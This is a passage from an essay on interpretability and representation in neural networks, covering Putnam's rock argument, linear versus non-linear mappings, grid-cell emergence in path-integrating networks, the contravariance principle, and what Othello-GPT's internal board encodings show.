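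Not every search succeeded. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 50 per cent, for an equality algorithm that stores the first object and does the rest in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping was too small, since the hidden layers did seem to contain the object's identity.

### The rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Suppose the machine alternates between ON and OFF, and a rock warming in the sun is at 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees at four successive moments. If we let ON mean 10 or 12 degrees and OFF mean 11 or 13, the rock goes through the same states as the machine: ON, OFF, ON, OFF. We could assign the temperatures to states differently to match any other sequence.

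The obvious reply is that this mapping describes only what happened to the rock, not what would have happened if its state had been different. David Chalmers therefore required a system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because its mappings do give the right results when we intervene on separate variables.

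The theorem is narrower than Putnam's conclusion in one respect, because it applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The task therefore still rules out any algorithm that computes AND instead of XOR. But if any mapping is allowed, only the task limits which algorithms can be attributed to the network, and looking inside it rules out no others. This is a serious problem for a mechanistic account such as Piccinini's, unless the account also specifies which mappings respect the organisation of a system's parts.

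### Linear mappings

The usual restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. There is a good reason for it, which XOR itself illustrates. The two inputs of an XOR network already determine the answer, so an unlimited mapping can find the answer in the input layer. But no linear mapping can. Suppose that a unit could read XOR directly from the inputs by giving them weights w₁ and w₂ and checking whether the sum exceeds a threshold t. It would need

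0 < t, w₁ > t, w₂ > t, and w₁ + w₂ < t

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t, which is more than t, so the last condition can't hold. The network therefore needs a hidden layer. Each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear mapping shows roughly what the next layer could use immediately. This distinguishes a layer that already contains the answer from one that contains only the information needed to compute it.

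Linear mappings also gave more believable results for the Pythia models. In the model with 410 million parameters, their agreement scores rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A flexible mapping had near-perfect scores throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings for this reason, and even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

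This restriction would also lead us to misdescribe some networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. No linear mapping separates the positions. Excluding such codes in advance is a guess about how networks work, even if usually a good one.

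Linear mappings can also be too permissive, as the "parasite features" in the last section showed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer a way to recognise these features. When they mapped a real feature, the grammatical number of the subject, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model predicts a singular verb, and those with plural subjects lay in the other region. In the addition task, prompts with and without a carried 1 all lay in a region where the answer doesn't change. The swap moved them out of that region in a direction unrelated to the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Checking where the inputs lie before the swap therefore helps show whether the model was already using the feature.

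However, no such restriction guarantees a single explanation. The XOR study's mappings to individual units were stricter than linear ones because they didn't even allow rotations, and several algorithms still passed.

### New inputs and further training

As we saw with the child and the arrows, Geiger and colleagues test whether an algorithm ascribed to a system predicts what the system will do with new inputs. They also test whether it predicts what the system will learn from further training.

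The mappings the theorem provides need not work on new inputs, because they can be lookup tables for the original ones. In the task about Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another. It failed, although similar mappings had worked on new sentences with familiar names. A mapping that captured something the model does with names in general should have worked on the new names too.

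The staircase light has only four possible inputs, so once we have tried them all, we can't test a network on new ones, but we can still train it further. Suppose two networks compute XOR, and their hidden units have exactly the middle values in our table. We retrain only the last layer, so that the light comes on when at least one switch is up. The network that follows the first procedure can learn this easily, because one of its middle values is already the answer. The other network can't learn it, because its middle values are both 0 when both switches are down and also when both are up. If we instead retrain the last layer so that the light comes on when only the downstairs switch is up, the second network can learn it and the first can't.

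This gives us a reason to assign different contents to the middle states, and the reason doesn't depend on how we like to describe them. It also fits task-based realism. As Geiger and colleagues note, Shea argued in 2007 that we are justified in ascribing representations to a network only if they are central to how it generalises.

The test has limits. Real hidden units have graded activations, so a trained network may retain some trace of which switch is up and be able to learn both new tasks, one more slowly. We also have to decide which new inputs and which further training matter. A mapping can generalise to new sentences but not to new names, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on mappings to vary with the kind of system and task.

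### Starting from a theory of content

If we had an independent theory of what the middle states represent, we could use it to reject any algorithm whose steps have the wrong contents. Geiger and colleagues mention this option, which fits Shagrir's semantic view.

It is difficult to find a theory that assigns contents to the network's middle states without presupposing which algorithm the network carries out. Correlation can't settle what the unit with thresholds at 0.151 and 0.397 represents, because the unit carries information both about whether the inputs match and about whether both are 1. Training can't settle it on its own either, since it rewarded the network only for its final answers. Shea's theory assigns contents to middle states by asking how they help the system carry out an algorithm, so we would have to know the algorithm first. The method used by Geiger and colleagues has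 the same problem.

A theory of content can be more useful for interpreting a system's inputs and outputs than its internal states. If we know that the inputs represent switches, we can exclude an interpretation on which they represent the weather. But this excludes none of the 56 formulas, because they have the same inputs and outputs and differ only in the steps between. Neander's view might do better with internal states, because it appeals to what a state has the function of responding to. But we would then have to say whether the unit's function is to respond to matching inputs or to two 1s, and its training gives us no obvious way to choose.

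### Treating explanations as equivalent

Some of these explanations may be equivalent, so we may not need to choose between all of them. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

This principle works well for the XOR formulas. Any network that implements the formula with "at least one" and "not both" also implements the one with "neither" and "both", with the labels swapped. The formulas are therefore equivalent and give the same content to each physical state. The two staircase procedures are not equivalent if we restrict the mappings, because a network whose hidden units register only "at least one" and "not both" can't follow a procedure that depends on which switch is up.

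Sun and Toneva also estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. The score is near 1 if there is no consistent difference and 0 if there is always a difference.

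They tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Comparisons between networks with the same solution scored high. Those between different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and those between sorting and counting methods scored only 0.01. All these networks do the same task almost perfectly, so the measure detects differences that the task does not determine.

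Earlier studies found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another for a sentence-completion task like the one about Juana and Kristi. The average scores agree with those studies, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

However, we shouldn't assume that rival explanations are usually equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the finding of Méloux and colleagues that a behaviour can have more than one explanation. It tests the different circuits it obtains and finds that they aren't functionally interchangeable.

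Sun and Toneva's principle also depends on which mappings we allow. They point out that if we allow all of them, almost any circuit counts as an implementation of any interpretation. The two staircase procedures would then be equivalent, even though only one of them lets a network that follows it learn to respond to just the downstairs switch by changing only its last layer.

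## Networks trained to keep track of position: whether harder tasks leave fewer possible codes

XOR is a very easy task, which may be why many explanations fit a network that computes it. Harder tasks may allow fewer solutions, in which case we could infer more about a system's internal states from its task. Networks trained to track a simulated animal's position have become a test case because some seemed to develop the same code as the brain.

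In this section, "task" means the input-output function, which maps a series of movements to a position. The training objective also specifies the form in which the network must report that position.

### Adding up movements

A rat that has wandered about in the dark looking for food can run home in a roughly straight line. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) explains that rodents can do this because they maintain an estimate of their position even without cues from outside. Updating such an estimate from one's own speed and direction is called *path integration*. If an animal starts at p₀ and has the velocities v₁, v₂, …, vₙ in successive intervals of length Δt, its position is

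pₙ = p₀ + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)Δt

If a rat runs 3 metres east from home and then 4 metres north, adding the two movements gives its distance from home, 5 metres, and the direction back.

Researchers suspect that part of this computation takes place in the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains *grid cells*. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules whose cells share the same lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. The nearby hippocampus contains *place cells*, which each fire at only one or a few places.

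A single grid cell fires at many places, so its firing alone doesn't identify the animal's position, but several modules with different spacings can do so together. Suppose an animal runs along a line, and one module's firing pattern repeats every 3 metres and another's every 4. At 7 metres, the animal is 1 metre into the first cycle and 3 metres into the second, and no other whole number of metres from 0 to 11 gives this pair. Storing the number 7 would identify the position equally well, so it isn't obvious why a path integrator should use a grid.

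### The networks of 2018

In 2018, two groups offered an answer after training *recurrent* networks, in which the state at each moment depends on the previous state as well as the new input. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported that grid-like patterns appeared in networks trained on navigation with velocity as input. Andrea Banino and colleagues wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If that was right, the task explained the code, and the brain has grid cells because it has to path-integrate.

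Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that neither result matched the brain very well. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square. The units in Banino's network had no higher grid scores (a measure of hexagonal symmetry) than smoothed random noise, and their activity usually froze when the simulated animal left the training area. Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal grids by keeping the hidden units' activations from going negative and choosing a particular pattern for the outputs. They took this as support for the link between path integration and grid cells.

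### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test whether learning to path-integrate produces grid-like units. Most learned to path-integrate accurately, but fewer than 10 per cent of those had any units that might count as grid-like.

Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square box 2.2 metres wide. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a high grid score. They varied the architecture, the nonlinear function, the learning algorithm, the form of the output and other settings. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which made grids easier to find. The figure of 10 per cent therefore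 depends on which settings they sampled.

Whether networks developed grid-like units depended most on the form of the output they were trained to produce. Networks that had to report two coordinates, or a distance and an angle, never developed them. Other networks had a large set of output units, each assigned to its own place in the box, as a stand-in for place cells. These networks developed no grid-like units when each output unit's target activity was highest near its place and fell with distance along a bell-shaped curve. Grid-like units appeared only when the target also included a surrounding ring of suppressed activity, which real place cells do not have.

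Even then, the result was fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues report that grids often appeared when the targets were 12 centimetres wide, but much less often at 11 or 13. The width also determined the spacing of the grid, and a network never developed more than one module. When the researchers gave the output units several places each and a variety of widths, as in real place cells, the networks located the animal just as accurately but had no grid cells.

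### Why a ring produces a grid

In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the hidden units must produce the place-cell pattern through a single layer of weights while keeping their activity low. They do this best by using the waves that are strongest in the required outputs. Each wave's strength depends on how similar the outputs must be at places a given distance apart.

Suppose that this similarity, along a line, has the shape of a narrow bump minus a wide one. If the bumps have heights α₁ and α₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂, the strength of a wave with frequency k is

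F(k) = α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

Without the second bump, F is greatest at k = 0, which corresponds to a constant rather than a repeating pattern. Subtracting the second bump can move the peak to a higher frequency. With heights of 1 and 1/4 and widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the strongest wave repeats about every 111 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles that distance, so the experimenter's choice of widths sets the spacing. In two dimensions, three such waves at 60 degrees to one another form a hexagonal grid, and Sorscher and colleagues show that requiring activations to be non-negative favours this combination.

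*When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the 2022 study, argues that the study confirms the theory, because grids appeared where the theory predicted them and not elsewhere. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) answers that the theory is about the required outputs. The theory does not involve velocity, and simple networks that receive no velocity signal also develop grids if they have the right targets. The 2023 paper also reports that many networks inside the range where the theory predicts grids developed none. The two sides still disagree about how narrow the successful range of widths is.

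On the main point, the evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues. Sorscher and colleagues themselves compared three architectures, one of which doesn't path-integrate. When they changed the outputs and banned negative values, that architecture produced the same square, irregular and hexagonal patterns as the other two. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

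Path integration may still explain part of the code. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of why grid cells exist, reports that requiring an efficient code can be enough to produce hexagonal grids, but the grids of different cells then point in different directions. When the network must also path-integrate, the grids line up, as they do within a module in the brain.

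Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that path integration is "not a sufficiently constraining task". They suggest adding demands, such as distinguishing very many places and correcting errors caused by noise. A task with all these demands would be harder, and perhaps only a grid code would satisfy it.

### The contravariance principle

In 2024, Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins generalised this idea into the *contravariance principle*, which holds that, for networks of a fixed size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions will be more alike. This would explain why networks trained to recognise objects or understand speech resemble the brain areas that do the same. We saw a small example when networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate.

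Cao and Yamins argued for the principle informally. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a precise version. (Both of them also signed the reply to Schaeffer and colleagues.) Take two networks, A and B, and a layer in each. Let z_A(x) be the list of weighted sums that the units in A's layer compute for an input x, before the nonlinear function, and let z_B(x) be the list for B. The layers are *weakly aligned* if one matrix T and one vector a give, for every input,

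z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

and T never maps two different vectors to the same one. This is a linear map followed by a fixed shift. The layers are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has a partner in B whose sum is the same up to a constant factor.

Weak alignment in one layer allows B's units to be arbitrary mixtures of A's. But if both networks use ReLU and are weakly aligned in two successive layers, they must be strongly aligned in the first, at least for the units that are *used*, meaning that their sums pass through 0 over the task's inputs and the result affects the next layer. ReLU's graph bends at 0, so A's next layer bends wherever one of A's sums passes through 0. If B's units are mixtures of A's, B's next layer bends in other places. No linear map can move a bend, so those next layers can't be weakly aligned.

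Yamins and Nayebi measure how difficult a task is for a layer by the fewest units in it that any network of that architecture could use to do the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, then at least 80 of A's units have partners in B.

Their main theorem starts from the last layer and works backwards. It assumes that:

- the nonlinear function is ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU;
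- the last layers of the two networks are already weakly aligned;
- every earlier layer is minimal, which roughly means that none of its units is redundant;
- the weights do not belong to an exceptional set, which random weights would have zero probability of hitting.

Under these conditions, all the earlier layers are strongly aligned. Their individual units match, which is a stronger result than a linear map between solutions. Another theorem covers networks whose last layers agree only approximately. The proofs are for networks without feedback, though Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to extend to recurrent networks.

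### What counts as a harder task

We can see what the theorem requires by building two small networks for the staircase light. Let A and B now be the two switches, with 1 for up. Both of these formulas use two ReLU units, and both give the right answer for all four positions:

- 2 ReLU(A + B − 0.5) − 6 ReLU(A + B − 1.5)
- ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

The hidden units of the first network depend only on how many switches are up. The second network's hidden units have the same values when both switches are up as when both are down. No map, linear or not, turns either hidden layer into the other. The theorem doesn't apply here because its proof compares the places where functions bend, and four separate inputs don't show any bends.

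If we replace the switches with dimmers that can take any value from 0 to 1, the two networks no longer perform the same task. With both dimmers at 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Once we specify what the light should do at every setting, at least one network is wrong. The task is now harder in the sense that it has more required answers, and this rules out a solution that used to work.

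The theorem doesn't conflict with what Schaeffer and colleagues found either, because it in effect treats the form of the output as part of the task. No linear map relates the last layer of a network that outputs two coordinates to that of a network that outputs the activity of hundreds of place cells, because place-cell activity rises and falls as the animal crosses the room.

But some of their networks had to report position in the same form. In one set of three that differed only in their random starting weights, all three learned to path-integrate, but one had high grid scores and the other two had low ones. If their units had matched one to one, their grid scores would have been similar. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the networks are recurrent and probably not minimal, but it shows that the theorem's assumptions can fail in the kind of network that people compare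 with the brain.

### How far trained networks differ

In 2025, Ann Huang and colleagues measured how much recurrent networks differ when they learn the same task from different random starting weights, which they call *solution degeneracy*. Yamins and Nayebi report that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics (how their activity changes over time) more similar but their weights more different.

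These results are compatible because many sets of weights give the same computation. If we double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weights out of it, nothing else changes. We can also renumber the units, and 100 units allow about 10¹⁵⁸ orders. Yamins and Nayebi add that networks can contain redundant and unused units. That fits the contravariance principle, but it also suggests that real networks often don't meet the theorem's requirement that they be minimal.

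Other studies found that networks trained on the same task can develop different kinds of dynamics. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, between 20 and 50 time steps apart, and has to produce a third after the same interval. Some networks go through one sequence of states while waiting for the second pulse and a different sequence afterwards. Others use a single sequence for both, and the second pulse returns them to an earlier point in it.

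Both kinds of network do the task well, but they behave differently when the second pulse comes later than it ever did in training. A network with a single countdown can reach the end and produce its output before the second pulse arrives. The 400 networks fell into only a handful of types, so the task narrowed the possibilities considerably but left more than one.

Turner and colleagues also trained 10,000 networks, each with only two units, to bring their state to a certain point at a certain time. Some networks settled near the point, others circled near it, and others passed through it and faded away. The task checked the state at only one moment, and small networks can solve a task that loose in quite different ways.

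Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, studied 20 networks trained to switch between four rhythms. The slowest rhythm always had its own population of units, but how far the three faster rhythms shared units varied from one training run to the next.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Trained networks can also be alike for reasons other than the task. Learning algorithms tend to find simple solutions, so a hundred networks may be similar only because of this bias. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for solutions that training tends to miss because of it.

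They first trained an ordinary network on a task. They then trained another network on the same task with a penalty for resembling the first. If the rows of X are the activity of the new network at different moments, and the rows of Y are the activity of the old one, the measure of resemblance is

r² = 1 − min ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices M. It is 1 if a linear map predicts the old network's activity perfectly from the new network's, and 0 if no linear map helps. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that directly produces the output, since any two networks that do the task must share that.

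One of Qian and Pehlevan's tasks is close to path integration. The network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to keep a running total of whichever signal the cue selects. They trained 40 ordinary networks with different starting weights, and all of them learned the same solution. For each cue, the network has a line of states at which it can rest, and its position along the line records the total. Linear maps predicted each network's activity almost perfectly from that of any other.

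The penalised networks kept the total in oscillating activity instead, and linear maps between them and the ordinary networks worked much worse. A linear probe also read the cue less accurately from the first penalised network, although a nonlinear probe could still recover it. In another task, where networks had to remember an angle, the resemblance disappeared once Qian and Pehlevan left out the activity that produces the output.

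So the 40 ordinary networks were similar partly because of how they were trained. The penalised networks usually did slightly worse under training conditions, and a stricter performance standard might exclude them. But one of them did better than the ordinary networks when the signals were very noisy, so a task with more noise might exclude the ordinary solution. Qian and Pehlevan used only simple tasks, and they suggest testing whether alternatives become harder to find as the demands on a network increase, as the contravariance principle predicts.

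### Linear maps between networks and brains

In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues used linear maps to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice. Networks trained to path-integrate predicted a mouse's cells nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. We would expect this result if the mouse's way were the only way to path-integrate well.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that some networks score higher simply because their activity varies in more independent ways, which gives a linear map more patterns to combine and lets it fit almost anything better. Across the kinds of network they examined, those with more varied activity had higher scores. They present this as preliminary, though other groups found the same relationship in vision and hearing. Yamins and Nayebi reply that in many such studies early layers match early brain areas and later layers match later ones, which varied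 activity alone wouldn't explain. That is a reasonable answer for the visual system, but it doesn't help much with a network that has a single recurrent layer.

### Position or only its structure

Suppose, all the same, that the strongest version of the principle is true and a linear map relates all the good solutions to a task. This would tell us a lot about information. If a linear probe reads a property from network B as w · z_B + c, we can substitute T z_A + a for z_B and get

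w · (T z_A + a) + c

which is a linear probe for network A. Since T never merges two vectors, the same works in the other direction. Whatever a linear probe can find in one solution, another can find in the rest. If the units also match one to one in every layer, the states have matching effects as well. Harding's criteria of information and use would then give the same verdict on both networks, and nobody could say that one of them represents position while the other, doing the same job in the same surroundings, represents something else.

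This makes the contents the same, but we still don't know what they are. A robot that path-integrates by counting wheel turns raises the same problem as the thermostat. When its wheels spin on ice, its internal state is wrong if it represents the robot's position, but accurate if it represents the wheels' total movement. Every other solution would be in a corresponding state, so we can't determine which of the two is represented by comparing solutions.

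We also can't tell from a linear map what the network is connected to. Sorscher and colleagues note that researchers have found grid-like firing in monkeys that depends on where the animal is looking, not where it is. Movements add up the same way for a gaze as for a rat, just as Marr's filter works the same way for light as for sound. A task-based realist can say the contents differ because getting home has stabilised one system and looking at the right things has stabilised the other, but that reason comes from the outcome in the world, not from the linear map.

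In *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that when neuroscientists call a state a representation of something, they use the structure of one domain as a model of another. This would explain why the structure is so useful by itself. If we call a network's states positions, we expect a step east followed by a step north to put the network in the same state as those steps in the opposite order. We can test this without deciding whether the states really represent positions. Richmond also mentions a dispute over whether place cells represent an animal's current location or the direction in which it intends to move. To settle that, we would need to separate the two in an experiment or find out what later parts of the brain use the cells for.

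Two systems can also represent the same thing without a linear map between them. One network might store a position of 7 metres as a single number, and another as 1 metre into a 3-metre cycle and 3 metres into a 4-metre cycle. No linear map takes the first code to the second, because the single number keeps growing as the position increases, while the distance into each cycle returns to zero. Yet both networks can report where the animal is and update their estimates after the next step.

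The task gives a realist good reason to treat the networks in Schaeffer and colleagues' study alike, whether or not they have grid cells. After the start, a path integrator receives only velocities, so it can't keep giving the right position unless its state carries information about that position. Tracking position therefore requires a state that varies with position, but that state doesn't have to be a grid.

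## A network that predicts Othello moves: which features of the board the task requires

A path integrator has to track a position because its output is a position. Researchers have found that networks trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello track the discs on the board in their internal states, although the networks only predict the next move.

In this section, "task" means the input-output function from the moves so far to the legal next moves. The training objective is to predict the move that actually came next. If a program chose each move at random from the legal ones, the best prediction gives each legal move the same probability, so a network that does well on the objective also does well on the task.

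### Lists of moves and a hidden board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of at most 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The network never received the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and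 trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent or so for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as little as 1.7 per cent, compared with about a quarter on the random network.

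*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the worry that the activations might record only the list of moves, and that a probe with a hidden layer might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from the list. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and let the network continue. If the altered board allowed N moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions and counted both wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. They did the same with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was therefore using something very like the information the probe had found.

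### Black and white, or mine and yours

The 2022 results suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that this result depended on how the discs were labelled. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player to move) or "yours". These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white never did better than 75 per cent.

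A single row of four squares shows why the task favours the relative labels:

| To move | Row by colour | Row by owner | Legal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | empty, white, black, empty | empty, yours, mine, empty | first |
| white | empty, black, white, empty | empty, yours, mine, empty | first |
| white | empty, white, black, empty | empty, mine, yours, empty | fourth |
| black | empty, black, white, empty | empty, mine, yours, empty | fourth |

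With relative labels, one rule covers every case. An empty square is legal if a line from it passes through one or more "yours" squares and then reaches a "mine" square. With colours, we need one rule for black and another for white, and we have to know whose turn it is. For example, the first and third rows of the table have the same colours but different legal squares.

We can still get the colours back. Let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square, and let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The relative label is then

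r = p × c

where 1 means "mine" and −1 means "yours". Since p × p is always 1, it follows that

c = p × r

Black moves first and the players alternate, so the number of moves so far gives us p, unless somebody has missed a turn.

This also explains why the linear colour probes failed. If the network stores p and r along separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives their product, for the same reason that no weighted sum of two inputs gives XOR. Discs cover about 53 per cent of the squares, averaged over a game, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed each disc's colour at random would be right about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5 per cent of the time. The real probes were right 75 per cent of the time, so they probably separated empty squares from occupied ones but did little better than chance on colour.

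### What makes one label better

The relative labels and the move number together give the colours, so we can't choose between relative and colour labels by how much information the network contains. But the relative labels are in what Baker and colleagues call a usable format. A later layer can pick out "yours" with a weighted sum, but it would need further computation to pick out "white".

Interventions give us a better reason to use the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Nanda and colleagues changed the state of a square by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. A test on a single move can't distinguish the two sets of labels, because if black is to move, changing a disc from "mine"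 to "yours" also changes it from black to white. But the same vector changes a white disc to black when white is to move, so if we described it in terms of colours, we would have to reverse the description after every move.

The choice of label can also affect what counts as a mistake. Suppose black misses a turn, but the network continues as if the players had alternated and predicts moves for the wrong side. If its states represent "mine" and "yours", it is wrong about every disc. If the state for a square represents a colour only in combination with the state for whose turn it is, the network is right about every colour and wrong only about the turn. I think "mine" is the better label, though the second description is tidier, because the interventions suggest that the later layers work directly from the relative states, and nothing so far shows that they ever compute a colour.

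Nanda and colleagues are more cautious and warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear code for distance, or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. They think the more natural description may depend on who is describing it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from Othello-GPT that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. In Othello, though, we can rely on the rules of the game as well as our own sense of what is natural. If we swap the colours of all the discs and also switch the player to move, the legal moves stay the same, so colour as such makes no difference to success.

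### Boards that allow the same moves

The task might not require the whole board either. Here are two rows of six squares, labelled for the player to move:

- empty, yours, mine, yours, mine, empty
- empty, yours, mine, mine, mine, empty

In both rows, the only legal move is on the first square, so a network can predict it without registering whose disc is on the fourth square. But after that move, the opponent in the upper row can play on the sixth square, trapping the disc on the fifth between that move and the opponent's disc on the fourth. In the lower row, the opponent has no discs left and can't move.

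*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a classic theorem about formal languages to show, in general, that a network can predict single moves almost perfectly while confusing many states. If a set of rules needs to distinguish two states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other, but the shortest such sequence may be long, so predicting the next move may not require telling the states apart.

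Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network allows the same continuations after different openings that reach the same board. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 out of 1. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 140,000 real games, mostly between strong players, scored 0.00. Vafa and colleagues also replaced 10 per cent of each network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random. Othello-GPT still completed 97 per cent of its games without an illegal move, but the network trained on real games completed only 5 per cent. Both sets of training games obey the same rules, but the moves in real games also give clues about what a good player would do. Li and colleagues found that the predictions of the network trained on real games depended on many squares that do not affect which moves are legal.

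Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked how networks that already predict legal moves learn something new. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, and between 99.2 and 99.9 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal. They then assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a copy of the network further on 100 examples, and recorded its answers for other positions. They repeated this with 100 different assignments. If a network generalises according to the board, it should give matching answers for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and unrelated answers for lists that lead to different boards. These are the scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

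| Network | Treats the same board alike | Separates boards with the same legal moves | Separates boards with different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.632 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

(Othello-GPT is a transformer, a design that can look back at every earlier token. The other four carry a summary forward from one move to the next.)

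Every network was worse at telling apart boards that allow the same moves than boards that allow different moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks generalise according to which moves are legal rather than according to the board. The test does not distinguish colours from relative labels, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

I'm less sure that it supports their conclusion. The positions all came from 210 ten-move openings, which contained the same moves in different orders. Boards that allow the same moves probably have more discs in common than boards that don't, so a network that represented every square and gave similar outputs for similar boards might produce the same gap.

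The recurrent networks are a further reason for caution. An RNN can't look back at earlier moves, so to keep predicting legal ones it has to preserve in its state any difference between two boards that will matter later, like the fourth square in our rows. The RNN's predictions were legal 99.2 per cent of the time, so it must preserve most of these differences, yet it too had a large gap. A network can therefore preserve a distinction without relying on it when it learns something new from 100 examples.

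Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks further on new questions about the board. One was whether black or white had more discs, which the list of legal moves doesn't determine. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves answered correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. So learning to predict moves had given it something useful about the rest of the board, including the colours. But when they trained networks to output the entire board, the boards were often wrong, and the incorrect ones frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

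As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a network needs less information about the discs to predict legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board. The accuracy of their board probes also fell near the end of the game. Yet adding the probes' vectors in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network seems to have learned shortcuts for late positions while still using the board.

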